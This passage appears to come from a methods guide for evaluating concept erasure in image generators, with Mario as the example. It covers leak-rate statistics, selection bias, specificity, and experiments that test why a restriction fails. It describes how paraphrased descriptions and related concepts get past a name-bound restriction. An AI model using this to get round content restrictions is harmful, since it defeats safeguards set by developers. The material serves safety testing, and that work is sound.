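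The rows for related concepts and chains of facts both show 50%, but only the first is useful. If we treat the pictures as independent, the 95% interval for related concepts runs from about 30% to 83%. The interval for chains of facts is much wider, from about 10% to 260%, because the original generator drew Mario only four times. The testers should report the chains-of-facts row as "not enough access to measure" and leave it out when they look for the worst type.

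The zero in the first row doesn't mean that the name never works. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 50 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so a true rate of about 6% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. To bring the limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 prompts without a leak.

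The test prompts have to differ substantially from one another. Fifty pictures from one description, each with new starting noise, mostly show how well the restriction handles that description. EMMA makes 30 pictures from each of five long descriptions per target. For any single target, that is closer to a sample of five than to a sample of 150, although averaging over 79 objects makes up for much of this.

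Picking out the worst type introduces a bias. If all seven types really leaked 10% of the time, the highest of the seven observed rates would average about 16%, just by chance. With dozens of languages in the test, the highest observed rate would be even further above the true rate. A simple fix is to write new prompts of the worst type and measure its leak rate again on those.

To measure specificity, the testers write 50 prompts for things similar to Mario, such as Luigi, Sonic the Hedgehog, or a firefighter with a bushy moustache. The original generator draws the right thing in 45 pictures and the restricted generator does so in 36, so the specificity score is 36/45, or 80%. On 50 prompts for unrelated things, the counts are 48 and 47, so the score is 98%. The erasure therefore did most of its damage to pictures of things similar to Mario, and a test on unrelated things alone would not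 have shown this.

### Telling the four views apart

The table of leaks doesn't yet show why the restriction leaks, because all four views are consistent with low access by name and higher access by description. To distinguish the first two views, testers need to know whether the model can name the target from the description.

Some image generators are built on language models, as Janus-Pro is, so testers can ask them questions as well as have them draw. Suppose this one is. The testers show the original model the 100 short and long descriptions and ask who each one describes. It names Mario for 60 of them. They then count the Marios in each group separately. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reference here is zero. The last two columns show two ways in which the same 32 leaks could have fallen:

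| Descriptions | Marios, original | Marios, restricted: result A | Marios, restricted: result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names Mario (60) | 50 | 21 (42%) | 10 (20%) |
| Model doesn't name him (40) | 25 | 11 (44%) | 22 (88%) |

Result A supports the first view, that the restriction is tied to the name. The model correctly identifies Mario from 60 of the prompts, but this makes no difference to how often he appears. Result B supports the second view, because the restriction mostly holds when the model identifies Mario and mostly fails when it doesn't.

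The percentages are residual access, which matters because the original model also does better on some descriptions than on others. He and colleagues ranked 100 descriptions of each of their 50 characters by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of the character's name. With no restriction, the model produced 26 of the characters from the closest descriptions and 16 from the most distant. A raw count of leaks would mix this difference with the effect of the restriction.

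Embedding similarity also complicates result B. The descriptions the model recognizes may be the ones whose embeddings lie close to "Mario", in which case a restriction tied to the name's embedding would cover them too. Testers should therefore compare recognized and unrecognized descriptions that are about equally similar to the name. If recognition still makes a large difference, the second view is the better explanation.

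If the generator can't answer questions, testers could ask a separate language model who the prompt describes, but that mostly tests the other model. They can test more directly whether the description and the name have similar effects inside the generator by putting the target's name in its negative prompt, as He and colleagues did.

Testing the third view requires a second round of training. The developer uses the same method to make two restricted copies of the model, with the same amount of forgetting when Mario is requested by name. One copy is trained only on named requests, and the other on both names and long descriptions. If the restriction covers only the kinds of requests in its training examples, the second copy should leak much less than the first on new long descriptions and about as much on related concepts. If it leaks less on every type of request, including types that neither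 copy trained on, the extra examples have probably taught the model something about Mario himself, which is closer to the second view.

The fourth view is about which remedy works, so testing it means comparing remedies. The testers put an output check on the original generator, set it to block no more of the similar things than the learned restriction did, and run the same 350 prompts. If the view is right, the share of Marios that gets through should be low and roughly equal for all seven types of prompt, whereas the learned restriction let through between 0% and 50%, depending on the type. If the check lets through as many Marios from descriptions as the learned restriction did, the fourth view is wrong for this target.
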